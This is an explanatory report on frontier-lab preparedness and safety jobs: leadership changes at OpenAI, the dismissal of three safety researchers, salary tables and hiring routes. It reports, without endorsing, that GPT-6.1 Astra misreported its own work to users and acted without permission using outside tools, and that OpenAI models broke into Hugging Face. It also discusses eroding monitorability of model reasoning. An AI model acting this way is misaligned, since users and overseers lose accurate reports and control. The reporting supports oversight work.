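Two professors interviewed for Business Insider's *Why OpenAI's $555,000 head of preparedness role may be hard to fill* doubted that OpenAI could fill the post well. Maura Grossman, a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo, called it "close to an impossible job" because the head would sometimes have to tell Altman to slow down or give up a goal. Richard Lachman, a professor of digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, thought a seasoned technology executive would fit better than another academic, since academics tend to be more cautious.

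Lachman's reason is strange if the job is to prevent catastrophes, since caution should help with that. But he was also predicting what OpenAI would want, which he thought was someone who could protect its reputation for safety without getting in the way of new products and growth. Grossman's objection is more serious because hiring someone with a different background wouldn't solve it.

### The person OpenAI chose

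Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro had been hired for the job, calling him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role". Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that Scandinaro came from a safety team at Anthropic.

He had been at Anthropic for about nine months. Mint's *Things to move fast* describes his earlier career based on his LinkedIn profile. He was a product manager at Google DeepMind from September 2022 to May 2025, working on synthetic data (training material that models generate) for Gemini, the company's main family of models. Before that he worked at Palantir (data-analysis software for companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies), Unity (software for building video games) and Everyday Robots (a robotics project owned by Google's parent company).

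Lachman was roughly right. OpenAI replaced a professor with someone from the technology industry, although Scandinaro was a product manager and member of technical staff rather than a senior executive. He had seen how two other frontier labs build models, and his product management experience is useful for fitting safety tests into a release schedule. He may have met national security customers at Palantir, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI chose him for that reason.

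In his first statement, he wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was a lot of work to do and not much time. Altman said the two of them would make changes across the whole company.

One appointment is limited evidence of how OpenAI chooses. It hasn't published who else it considered, and a strong security applicant may have turned the job down or never applied. Still, OpenAI wrote a listing whose requirements a security expert could meet, then hired someone from a frontier lab. When two candidates for a less senior job are otherwise close, labs will probably also prefer the one with frontier lab experience.

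### Who is in charge now

Scandinaro led the whole team for about six months. On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving. Stan describes him as another insider, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and succeeded Weng as head of the department in 2024. He worked on alignment, on using written rules to reward good behaviour in training, and on the preparedness evaluations.

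Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the change in a memo that also placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. She had earned her doctorate in machine learning at MIT in Madry's research group, so she had much the same training as the first head of Preparedness. By August a company spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", without "interim".

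It is still unclear whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it in identical words to The Next Web and to ETV Bharat, for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). But OpenAI described separate leaders under Jain, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this is roughly the arrangement the Financial Times reported. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

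OpenAI's careers pages still described a Preparedness team in October and November 2026. This doesn't settle the dispute, because companies often leave old descriptions up and OpenAI could be using the name for people who now work in several groups.

Much of this is a disagreement about a name, but Constantin also argues that no single team now has a complete view, whereas OpenAI had advertised in December for one person to be responsible for everything from threat models to mitigations. That could matter for a risk that falls under more than one team. OpenAI's own models used cyber skills to break into Hugging Face in July, so it isn't obvious whether a cyber lead or somebody responsible for loss of control should have anticipated it. Jain can in principle combine what the teams know, but she also has the rest of the department to run.

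Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the new arrangement would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A specialist who works beside the people training a model may notice a problem weeks before a central team gets a copy to test.

The Financial Times gave a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI was cutting secondary projects to concentrate on its main business before going public. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* (2026) adds that OpenAI had already dissolved three other teams concerned with long-term risk: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. These earlier closures make the Financial Times' explanation more plausible, but they don't show that fewer people are doing the work. Nobody appears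 to have lost a job in the July change.

Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI. Infobae and Adnkronos reported in August that he would now concentrate on the implications of recursive self-improvement. He may be the self-improvement leader mentioned in OpenAI's statement, which didn't name him. Neither OpenAI nor the press has made clear whether he kept his title. Of the risks he was hired to cover, he now seems to be responsible for the one with the shortest record.

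### Where the security people went

OpenAI hires senior people from security and national defence, but mostly for posts other than leading preparedness work. In June 2026 it hired a security veteran to lead its cyber team. This fits the pattern in the listings for more junior jobs.

Others have joined the board or taken roles in external relations. OpenAI (2024) announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had run the National Security Agency, was joining the board and its Safety and Security Committee. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as a counsellor on national security. His job is to advise on how governments and allies can use AI for defence and cyber resilience, and to explain their needs to OpenAI's teams. This is not a safety post, so his appointment is not evidence that labs want military people to manage the risks of their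 models.

Paul Christiano, who joined the same committee as Nakasone in September 2026, has a very different background. He is a former OpenAI alignment researcher who helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and called these numbers subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He expects that automating AI research could speed up progress enormously, and he worries that training agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control.

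OpenAI has appointed Nakasone, a former intelligence chief, and Christiano, an alignment theorist, to oversee the same work. Nakasone has dealt with state hackers and run a very large secret organisation. Christiano has spent years working on failures that don't involve a human attacker. A board committee can combine their experience in a way that a single head of Preparedness can't.

The other labs have also favoured technical people. Anthropic built its Frontier Red Team under Logan Graham, who had studied machine learning at Oxford and worked on science and technology policy in the British prime minister's office. In 2024, Google DeepMind put Anca Dragan in charge of AI safety and alignment. She is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who researched how robots can work with people and infer what they want. Graham's background is closer to national security than Dragan's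 because he worked in government, but his work there was on science and technology policy.

There are only a few cases, and labs may have picked technical leaders partly because they already knew them. But the pattern is consistent with the job, since the head of a preparedness team has to decide whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to, and can hire a hacker or a virologist to help with the details.

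### Whether the head can delay a launch

Grossman worried about authority. A leader with every relevant skill could still fail without it, because a capability evaluation improves safety only if a bad result can change what the company does.

OpenAI's rules don't let the head of Preparedness change it alone. The head's duty in the listing is to make sure that results "directly inform launch decisions", but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum raised this problem when the team was new. In the comments on *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, one asked how the company would respond to evidence that it had to stop doing something it had strong incentives to do, such as speeding up AI progress.

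OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, and in late September it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what its own researchers had found. Jain told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

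The cancellation is good evidence that safety findings can stop a release, but weaker evidence that a safety leader can stop one over the chief executive's objections. A model that misleads its users is also a bad product, and Altman presented the cancellation as the normal course of business. OpenAI also lost little by cancelling, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and planned to use the same base model for later versions. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and the leadership thought safe enough, but that Jain wanted to hold back.

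For the head of a preparedness team, authority probably matters as much as skill, but can't replace it. It took skill to design the tests that revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty, and an official with a veto but poor technical judgement might have blocked a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. For more junior staff, skill matters more than authority, as long as someone above them can act on what they find. A candidate for a senior post would benefit from asking who can overrule the head, how often that has happened, and whether the head can take a disagreement directly to the board.

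Some people who have done the work think the labs shouldn't hold this authority alone. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, October 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In most countries, a nuclear operator can't start a reactor without a licence from an outside regulator, even if its own safety manager approves.

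### The dismissals of October 2026

A few days later, the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None of them headed a department, but all three were close to the year's most sensitive safety work.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all came from AI safety research rather than security, and their careers are a fair sample of how people below the top level get into this field. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, explains that Korbak wrote his doctorate on aligning language models with reinforcement learning and then worked at Anthropic. Wang was an intern on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and then returned to OpenAI to help run its programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni was a founding member of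 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It had earlier told The Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but it didn't publish the details.

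The researchers gave longer accounts, each different. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without examples, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. That ability depends on models writing out their thinking in a form that people and other systems can check.

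Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve this kind of monitoring. He said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied doing so. Korbak and colleagues write that Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access after she asked for it to end. They say she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny giving The Information, a technology news site, its story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

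Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The researchers have given specific explanations that OpenAI could contradict if they were false, which counts in their favour, but employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove anything about these three people.

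Even on OpenAI's version of events, Korbak and his colleagues had the authority to raise an alarm, speak to board members and executives, and work with outside investigators only as long as the company trusted them. People from security or intelligence may find this part of the job familiar, since they are used to strict rules about who may see what. They may also be less likely to get into trouble over a misdirected email. But the researchers complained that the rules for working with outsiders were still being written during the investigation, and experience of following clear rules helps less in that situation.

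The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. Mowshowitz replied that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so only its later actions could reassure anyone.

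OpenAI has since acted on at least one of the requests. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it hasn't. The arrangement includes protocols for discussions with employees, settling disputes and publishing results. Like the head of Preparedness, these assessors can't stop a launch, but OpenAI can't dismiss them as employees, and its leadership would find it difficult to ignore a published warning from them.

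## What do these jobs pay?

Frontier labs advertise base salaries of roughly $160,000 to $700,000 a year for safety jobs, before bonuses and company shares. Jobs training models or writing software usually pay more than jobs that call for knowledge of weapons, often by about 50%.

The labs publish these figures mainly because the law requires it. Since 2023, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has required employers with 15 or more staff to include a pay range in job advertisements. New York and Washington State have similar laws. California's rule covers only the salary or hourly wage that an employer reasonably expects to pay, so a lab can leave out shares and bonuses, which may be the largest part of the offer.

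The highest pay range is for Anthropic's *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, who runs the company's research on defending the world against AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is a job for a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) prepares for possible attacks from the inside by the company's own AI agents. Anthropic's lowest range in the table is for its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026).

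| Lab | Role | Base salary | Midpoint | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | $485,000–$690,000 | $587,500 | Undated |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks | $380,000–$500,000 | $440,000 | Online November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety | $380,000–$500,000 | $440,000 | Online October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Agent Safety | $380,000–$500,000 | $440,000 | Undated |
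| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | $320,000–$485,000 | $402,500 | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks | $310,000–$460,000 | $385,000 | January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 | Undated |
| Anthropic | Red Team Engineer, Safeguards | $320,000–$405,000 | $362,500 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats | $293,000–$405,000 | $349,000 | May 2026 |
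| OpenAI | Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents | $293,000–$405,000 | $349,000 | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Threat Modeler | $325,000 | $325,000 | Undated |
| Anthropic | Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm | $285,000–$330,000 | $307,500 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear | $245,000–$285,000 | $265,000 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Model Policy Manager | $207,000–$295,000 | $251,000 | Undated |
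| OpenAI | Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist | $158,400–$320,000 | $239,200 | Undated |

### How the ranges changed in 2026

A midpoint is only a rough guide to what anyone earns, and several of these ranges changed within the year. In May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for the self-improvement researcher job. By October the minimum had risen by $85,000 and the maximum by $55,000. The range for the cyber-risk job rose by the same amounts from OpenAI's earlier advertisement.

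The pay range for the biological and chemical risk job, by contrast, fell. OpenAI first listed the job at $310,000 to $460,000 in January, but Axios found it listed at $295,000 to $445,000 in July.

Anthropic's changes were larger. In March it offered $320,000 to $850,000 for the Frontier Red Team researcher. It later kept the minimum but cut the maximum to $485,000, which lowered the midpoint from $585,000 to $402,500. The March range probably covered more levels of seniority, because Anthropic wanted senior candidates for this job to set research strategy as well. The lead's job also has two published ranges. The maximum is $755,000 in a 21 July copy of Anthropic's *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (2026) and $690,000 on Effective Altruism's job board, which is the figure in the table.

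An applicant should check the current listing before negotiating. The minimum salary is often more informative, since a very high maximum may apply only to a few senior people.

### Shares and bonuses

At OpenAI, shares can be worth several times the base salary. Stock-based compensation there averaged $1.5 million per worker in 2025, when the company had about 4,000 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. After adjusting for inflation, that was about six times what Google was paying when it went public.

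A cyber-risk researcher who earned the midpoint salary of $440,000 and received the average share award would make $1.94 million in total, less than a quarter of it from base salary. Most people probably receive less than the average award, because a few very large awards to star researchers pull it up. The average award is also an accounting cost, which may differ a lot from what an employee eventually gets by selling the shares.

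Bonuses may widen the pay gap between researchers and everyone else. CTech, Calcalist's English edition, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to research and engineering staff, some worth several million dollars. It isn't clear how many recipients worked on safety, but a policy manager or an abuse investigator would be less likely to qualify.

Anthropic pays its staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive after meeting certain conditions. Most of these awards require four years of service, and they also depended on the company's planned stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion of share-based pay in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Neither figure includes the restricted stock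 units, because the listing was not yet certain.

The value of a share award depends heavily on when the employee joined. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that people familiar with the plans expected the listing to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. An employee who received shares when the company was worth a small fraction of that could be far richer than a later recruit with the same job and salary. New recruits may not see such gains, and their shares could fall in value.

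### Research pay against policy and enforcement pay

OpenAI's two jobs on biological and chemical risk can be compared fairly directly because they are at the same company and deal with the same harms. The policy manager job requires strong knowledge of chemistry or biology and the researcher job doesn't, but the researcher's midpoint of $385,000 is about 1.5 times the policy manager's $251,000. The midpoint of the researcher's July range, $370,000, is still 1.47 times as much.

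At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team researcher's midpoint of $402,500 is also about 1.5 times the nuclear analyst's $265,000. This comparison is weaker because the ratio would be 2.2 with the March range for the researcher, and because the two jobs deal with different harms. The researcher works on cyber harm, and the analyst for that harm has a midpoint of $307,500, which lowers the ratio to only about 1.3.

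### Why machine-learning jobs pay more

OpenAI offers its Agent Safety researcher at least $380,000 and doesn't require previous safety work. It offers its biosafety specialist, who needs eight years of technical experience, at most $320,000. A shortage of people with machine-learning skills is probably the main reason for this gap of at least $60,000.

The labs also seem to pay well for scarce skills other than machine learning, such as building or breaking complicated systems. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* role had a pay range of $324,000 to $490,000, with a midpoint above that of the Frontier Risk Mitigations researcher. Its *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* role pays up to $490,000 for finding flaws in the company's AI agents. For that role, OpenAI wants seven years of hands-on security testing and some experience with the security of AI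 systems, but treats a background in AI or data science as a bonus.

Competition with the labs' own capabilities teams, which make models more able, also affects safety pay. A good safety researcher can often do capabilities work too, so a lab that paid much less for safety would lose people to those teams. OpenAI's ranges fit this explanation. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, a job on the team behind the company's reasoning models, pays $295,000 to $445,000, the same as several safety research jobs did before the increases. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job improving ChatGPT's abilities, pays $380,000 to $500,000, the same as the newer safety research jobs. Some capabilities jobs pay less, such as OpenAI's *Researcher, Context* (2026), whose range was $250,000 to $380,000.

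At Anthropic, the capabilities job pays much more. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) offers $500,000 to $850,000 for training Claude to write better software. The bottom of that range is $15,000 above the top of the later Frontier Red Team range. Someone qualified for both jobs would give up a good deal of base salary by choosing to work on risk. This compares only two jobs, so the gap may not hold across the company.

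Seniority explains much of the pay variation within a type of job but little of the gap between types. The Frontier Red Team lead's salary midpoint is about 1.5 times that of the team's researcher, a gap as large as the one between research and policy at OpenAI. But seniority can't explain why someone with eight years of work on biological weapons earns less than someone with a machine learning background and no safety experience. OpenAI calls its Model Policy Manager job "a senior role" but pays at most $295,000.

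The remaining possibility is that labs place less value on knowledge of the harm itself. The salaries are consistent with this, but pay depends on what other employers would offer as well as on how useful the work is. A machine-learning engineer can get offers from several rich AI companies, while a specialist in nerve agents is more likely to choose between a university, a government laboratory and a defence contractor. A lab can therefore hire the specialist for less, even if it badly needs them.

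Anthropic's pay for enforcement analysts shows how hard it is to infer a lab's priorities from its salaries. The cyber analyst earns about 16% more than the nuclear analyst at the midpoint. The cyber analyst must be able to analyse data with SQL or Python, but the higher pay isn't only for cyber skills, because the analyst for violence and extremism has the same range, $285,000 to $330,000, according to Effective Altruism's job board. The nuclear analyst may be at a lower level.

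### What security professionals can earn

The Frontier Red Team lead's pay is the best evidence that security expertise combined with AI research can be worth more than either alone. The midpoint of the lead's salary range is $147,500 above the highest midpoint for any OpenAI safety researcher in the table, and the top is well above the $555,000 that OpenAI offered its Head of Preparedness. Anthropic wants the lead to hire and direct a team of cybersecurity researchers, decide how widely to share models with advanced hacking skills, and influence how the company trains Claude.

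Part of that salary pays for management and for responsibility at the highest levels of the company. A technical employee at Anthropic can earn more, since the midpoint for the Code RL engineer is $675,000.

Security professionals don't necessarily earn more by moving into preparedness work. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security*, a job in the Security department, pays $266,000 to $445,000, with a midpoint of $355,500. The security researcher job on the Preparedness team involves similar problems and has a slightly lower midpoint of $349,000. Machine-learning skills make a bigger difference to pay, as in the cyber-risk job at $440,000.

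Anthropic pays about as much for less technical security work as it pays its enforcement analysts. Its *Insider Risk Investigator*, who looks into possible leaks or sabotage by employees, earns $245,000 to $305,000 and needs five to eight years of experience. *Audit, Security GRC* (2026) offers $255,000 to $270,000 for organising outside audits of the company's security (GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance). Someone in either job who became a nuclear or cyber analyst would work on a new subject for similar pay. Security managers earn more, and Anthropic has offered $405,000 to $485,000 for one who leads engineers.

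All of these salaries are high for the profession. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage for information security analysts at $124,910 in May 2024, less than half the minimum for Anthropic's audit job. The national figure includes junior staff and people in much cheaper places than San Francisco, so an experienced analyst in that city would gain less than the difference between the two figures by moving to a lab.

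### Government and non-profit pay

Governments can't match these salaries under their normal rules. The General Schedule, which sets pay for most white-collar US federal employees, has a maximum of just under $200,000. That is less than the minimum for OpenAI's chemical and biological policy job, though some agencies have special authority to pay more for technical skills. In Britain, the AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but well below the starting salary for a safety researcher at OpenAI.

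Non-profit evaluators such as METR have more freedom over salaries than government departments do. A well-funded one could match a lab's base salary, but it has no shares to give its staff. Based on OpenAI's 2025 average, the lack of shares alone would leave an employee $1.5 million a year worse off.

Pay gaps this large probably affect where people work, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Axios wrote in July that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government", without giving any numbers. Pay may not explain why few new AI PhDs go into government, because people also join labs for the computing power, the colleagues and early access to the most capable models. Jasmine Wang left the AI Security Institute for OpenAI, but that doesn't show she moved for money. Better evidence would come from surveys of people who turned down or left government jobs, or from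 changes in recruitment after an agency raised its pay.

### Pay and independence

A safety researcher who owns shares in a lab has a financial interest in launches that their own tests might delay. Unvested shares give the researcher another reason to avoid disputes, because employees who resign or lose their jobs usually forfeit them. OpenAI also reserves the right to change base pay based on individual, team or company results, although many employers do the same.

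The best-documented case of a lab using pay to discourage criticism is OpenAI's. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an exit agreement promising not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

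Kokotajlo's refusal shows that the pressure can fail, but we can't tell from it how many people signed and kept quiet. The researchers whose findings led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra presumably owned shares, which is also mildly encouraging. Wealth can also make people more independent. An employee who has already sold a few million dollars of shares can afford to resign over a safety decision, while a recent recruit with a San Francisco mortgage and four years left to earn an award may find it much harder.

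Giving up shares wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Sam Altman owned no equity in OpenAI as of February 2026, according to Fore, but he still had his position and reputation at stake in the company's success. A lab could, however, reduce the financial pressure on its safety staff by letting them keep shares they haven't yet earned if it dismisses them after they raise a concern in good faith. Applicants for senior safety jobs have some bargaining power and could reasonably ask for this.

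## How do people get these jobs, and is there a recognised qualification?

Preparedness work has no recognised qualification. People get into it by answering an advertisement, doing a paid fellowship, or moving from government, defence or another lab. Labs mainly want to know how someone works in practice, which some of these routes show much better than others.

### Direct applications and moves between labs

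Labs usually don't know the people who answer their job advertisements. If a job doesn't require safety experience, like the Agent Safety job at OpenAI, the lab has to judge applicants on ability they have shown elsewhere, which labs do with technical tests and interviews. Anthropic's selection process for its research fellows, for example, starts with an application and a reference check, followed by technical assessments and interviews, and ends with a research discussion. The assessments can show whether someone writes working code, and the discussion can show whether they can choose a sensible experiment and explain it.

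A few hours of tests reveal little about how a person would handle a vague project over several months. MATS Research, an organisation that trains and mentors new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that employers relied most on having worked with the candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. These were far more informative to them than credentials, interviews or even publications.

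That preference helps people who already work at a lab. When OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, some of its staff probably knew his work or knew someone who did. Labs also fill many jobs from their own engineering teams, especially those that involve adding safety measures to products. These engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and MATS Research concluded that nobody can learn to do this outside a frontier lab. Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models.

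### Moves from government and defence

Labs recruit from government and defence mostly for knowledge of a particular harm, as in Anthropic's jobs dealing with weapons risks. Much of the work in those fields is secret, so a good applicant may have no publications to show. The lab then has to rely on references, past job titles and questions from its own experts.

People also move from labs into government. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the European Union's safety rules for the most capable models praise the UK AI Security Institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They credit the institute's own head-hunting team, trips to California, unusually high pay for government and fast hiring. Someone who has worked at the institute, such as Jasmine Wang, may be easier for a lab to hire than most officials because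 the institute tests models before release.

Government experience may be the scarcest qualification for policy jobs. MATS Research heard that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how officials make policy. People learn most of this by working in government. Only a few of the 23 interviews covered governance, so this finding is less certain than those about technical staff.

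### Anthropic's fellowship

A fellowship works as a long, paid work test. Anthropic's fellowship pays people to do safety research for four months with guidance from its staff. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered its AI Security Fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs. Over four months, that is roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000 for research. The weekly pay is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, which is less than Anthropic pays its nuclear enforcement analysts but close to the top of the normal US federal pay scale.

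Anthropic listed five possible mentors for the security fellows, including Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking the defences of machine-learning models. Mentors pitch ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor into a project meant to produce a public result, such as a paper. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public services rather than Anthropic's internal systems. This protects the company's secrets and makes the work easier for outsiders to check, but the work doesn't show whether a fellow could navigate a lab's enormous codebase, which MATS Research's interviewees listed among the skills candidates lack.

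Two projects show what security fellows do. In one, fellows built AI agents that found flaws a thief could exploit to steal $4.6 million from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. The agents also found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws). In an earlier project, a fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic made this a key part of its safeguards. The smart-contract project required an attacker's skills, while the jailbreak project was closer to the classifier work in OpenAI's listings.

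Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, but they must be fluent in Python. For security fellows, Anthropic also values penetration testing experience, bug bounty awards and reported CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. It doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so applicants need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate safety and security tracks, along with three others, for the group starting in January 2027.

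Anthropic reported in autumn 2026 that more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025, that over 65% had published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company full time. If that share held for all 200, Anthropic would have hired about 70 people this way. The earlier security listing gave a higher figure, over 40%, but it counted job offers, which some people turn down.

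The hiring rate is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the fellowship helps, because Anthropic selects able people and might have hired some of them anyway. Anthropic also doesn't publish a separate rate for security fellows. A mid-career security engineer who leaves a permanent job for the fellowship takes a real risk, because most fellows don't end up at Anthropic, though many find safety work elsewhere.

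### OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge

OpenAI tried a quicker way to find talent when it set up the Preparedness team in October 2023. It ran a public contest until the end of that year, offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for its models, and said it would look for recruits among the top entrants. OpenAI's *Preparedness Challenge* asked entrants to imagine that they were malicious and had unrestricted access to the company's models for text, images and speech, and to describe in up to three pages the most unusual catastrophic misuse that was still probable. It also asked them to imagine that they had joined the team, and to write a few hundred more words.

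Hundreds of people entered the contest. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, staff graded the entries on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of possible damage and clarity. The best entries included a proof of concept and showed what AI added to methods that didn't use it. Winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in an important country, tampering with patients' doses of medicine and crashing planes by interfering with radio signals.

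About 70% of entrants to OpenAI's contest stressed that the models could make malicious people more persuasive, for example in radicalising others online. Persuasion was already on the list of risks that OpenAI published with the contest, and it isn't one of the three areas that the company's Preparedness Framework now tracks. Most entrants therefore emphasised a known risk, which suggests that the ability to think of new threats is rare and worth testing for. But the contest didn't test whether entrants could build an evaluation or a safeguard, and OpenAI didn't report whether it hired any winners.

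### What safety teams say they lack

Interviews with employers show a change in what they want most. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues based on 31 interviews, found that frontier labs wanted "Iterators", experienced experimenters with a machine-learning background, to work through a backlog of experiments. By the end of 2025, employers still wanted Iterators, but the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can only mentor a few juniors well, so organisations mostly hired people who needed little supervision.

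AI tools may be making these jobs harder for beginners to get. Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers get more out of coding agents because they notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with good judgement about which research to do.

These findings have limitations. MATS Research chose whom to interview and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also runs fellowships, so it has an interest in finding that they are useful. Its interviewees disagreed on how long a trial should be. Some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

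*The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also calls for more mid-career professionals and experienced managers. Yet such people struggle to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on 25 interviews, describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy. They called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. A likely reason is that employers want senior people but mainly trust references from within the field. A security manager may have twenty years of excellent references, but from people the lab doesn't know.

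There appears to be no public count of how many safety staff came from security, machine learning or policy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives staff numbers by organisation, such as 50 at the AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, and sorts organisations by research area, but it doesn't record what people did before. Any claim about the usual background therefore rests on job listings and the careers of a few well-known people.

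### Certificates in security

One of the best-known security certificates is CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional), which normally requires an exam and five years of relevant work. Holders must do further training to keep it. In its October 2026 advertisement for a security auditor, Anthropic described CISSP and two auditing certificates as "welcome but not required". The preparedness listings name no certificates, which isn't surprising if they are optional even for an auditor. A CVE (a public record of a security flaw) is probably more useful to an applicant because anyone can look it up and see that the flaw was real.

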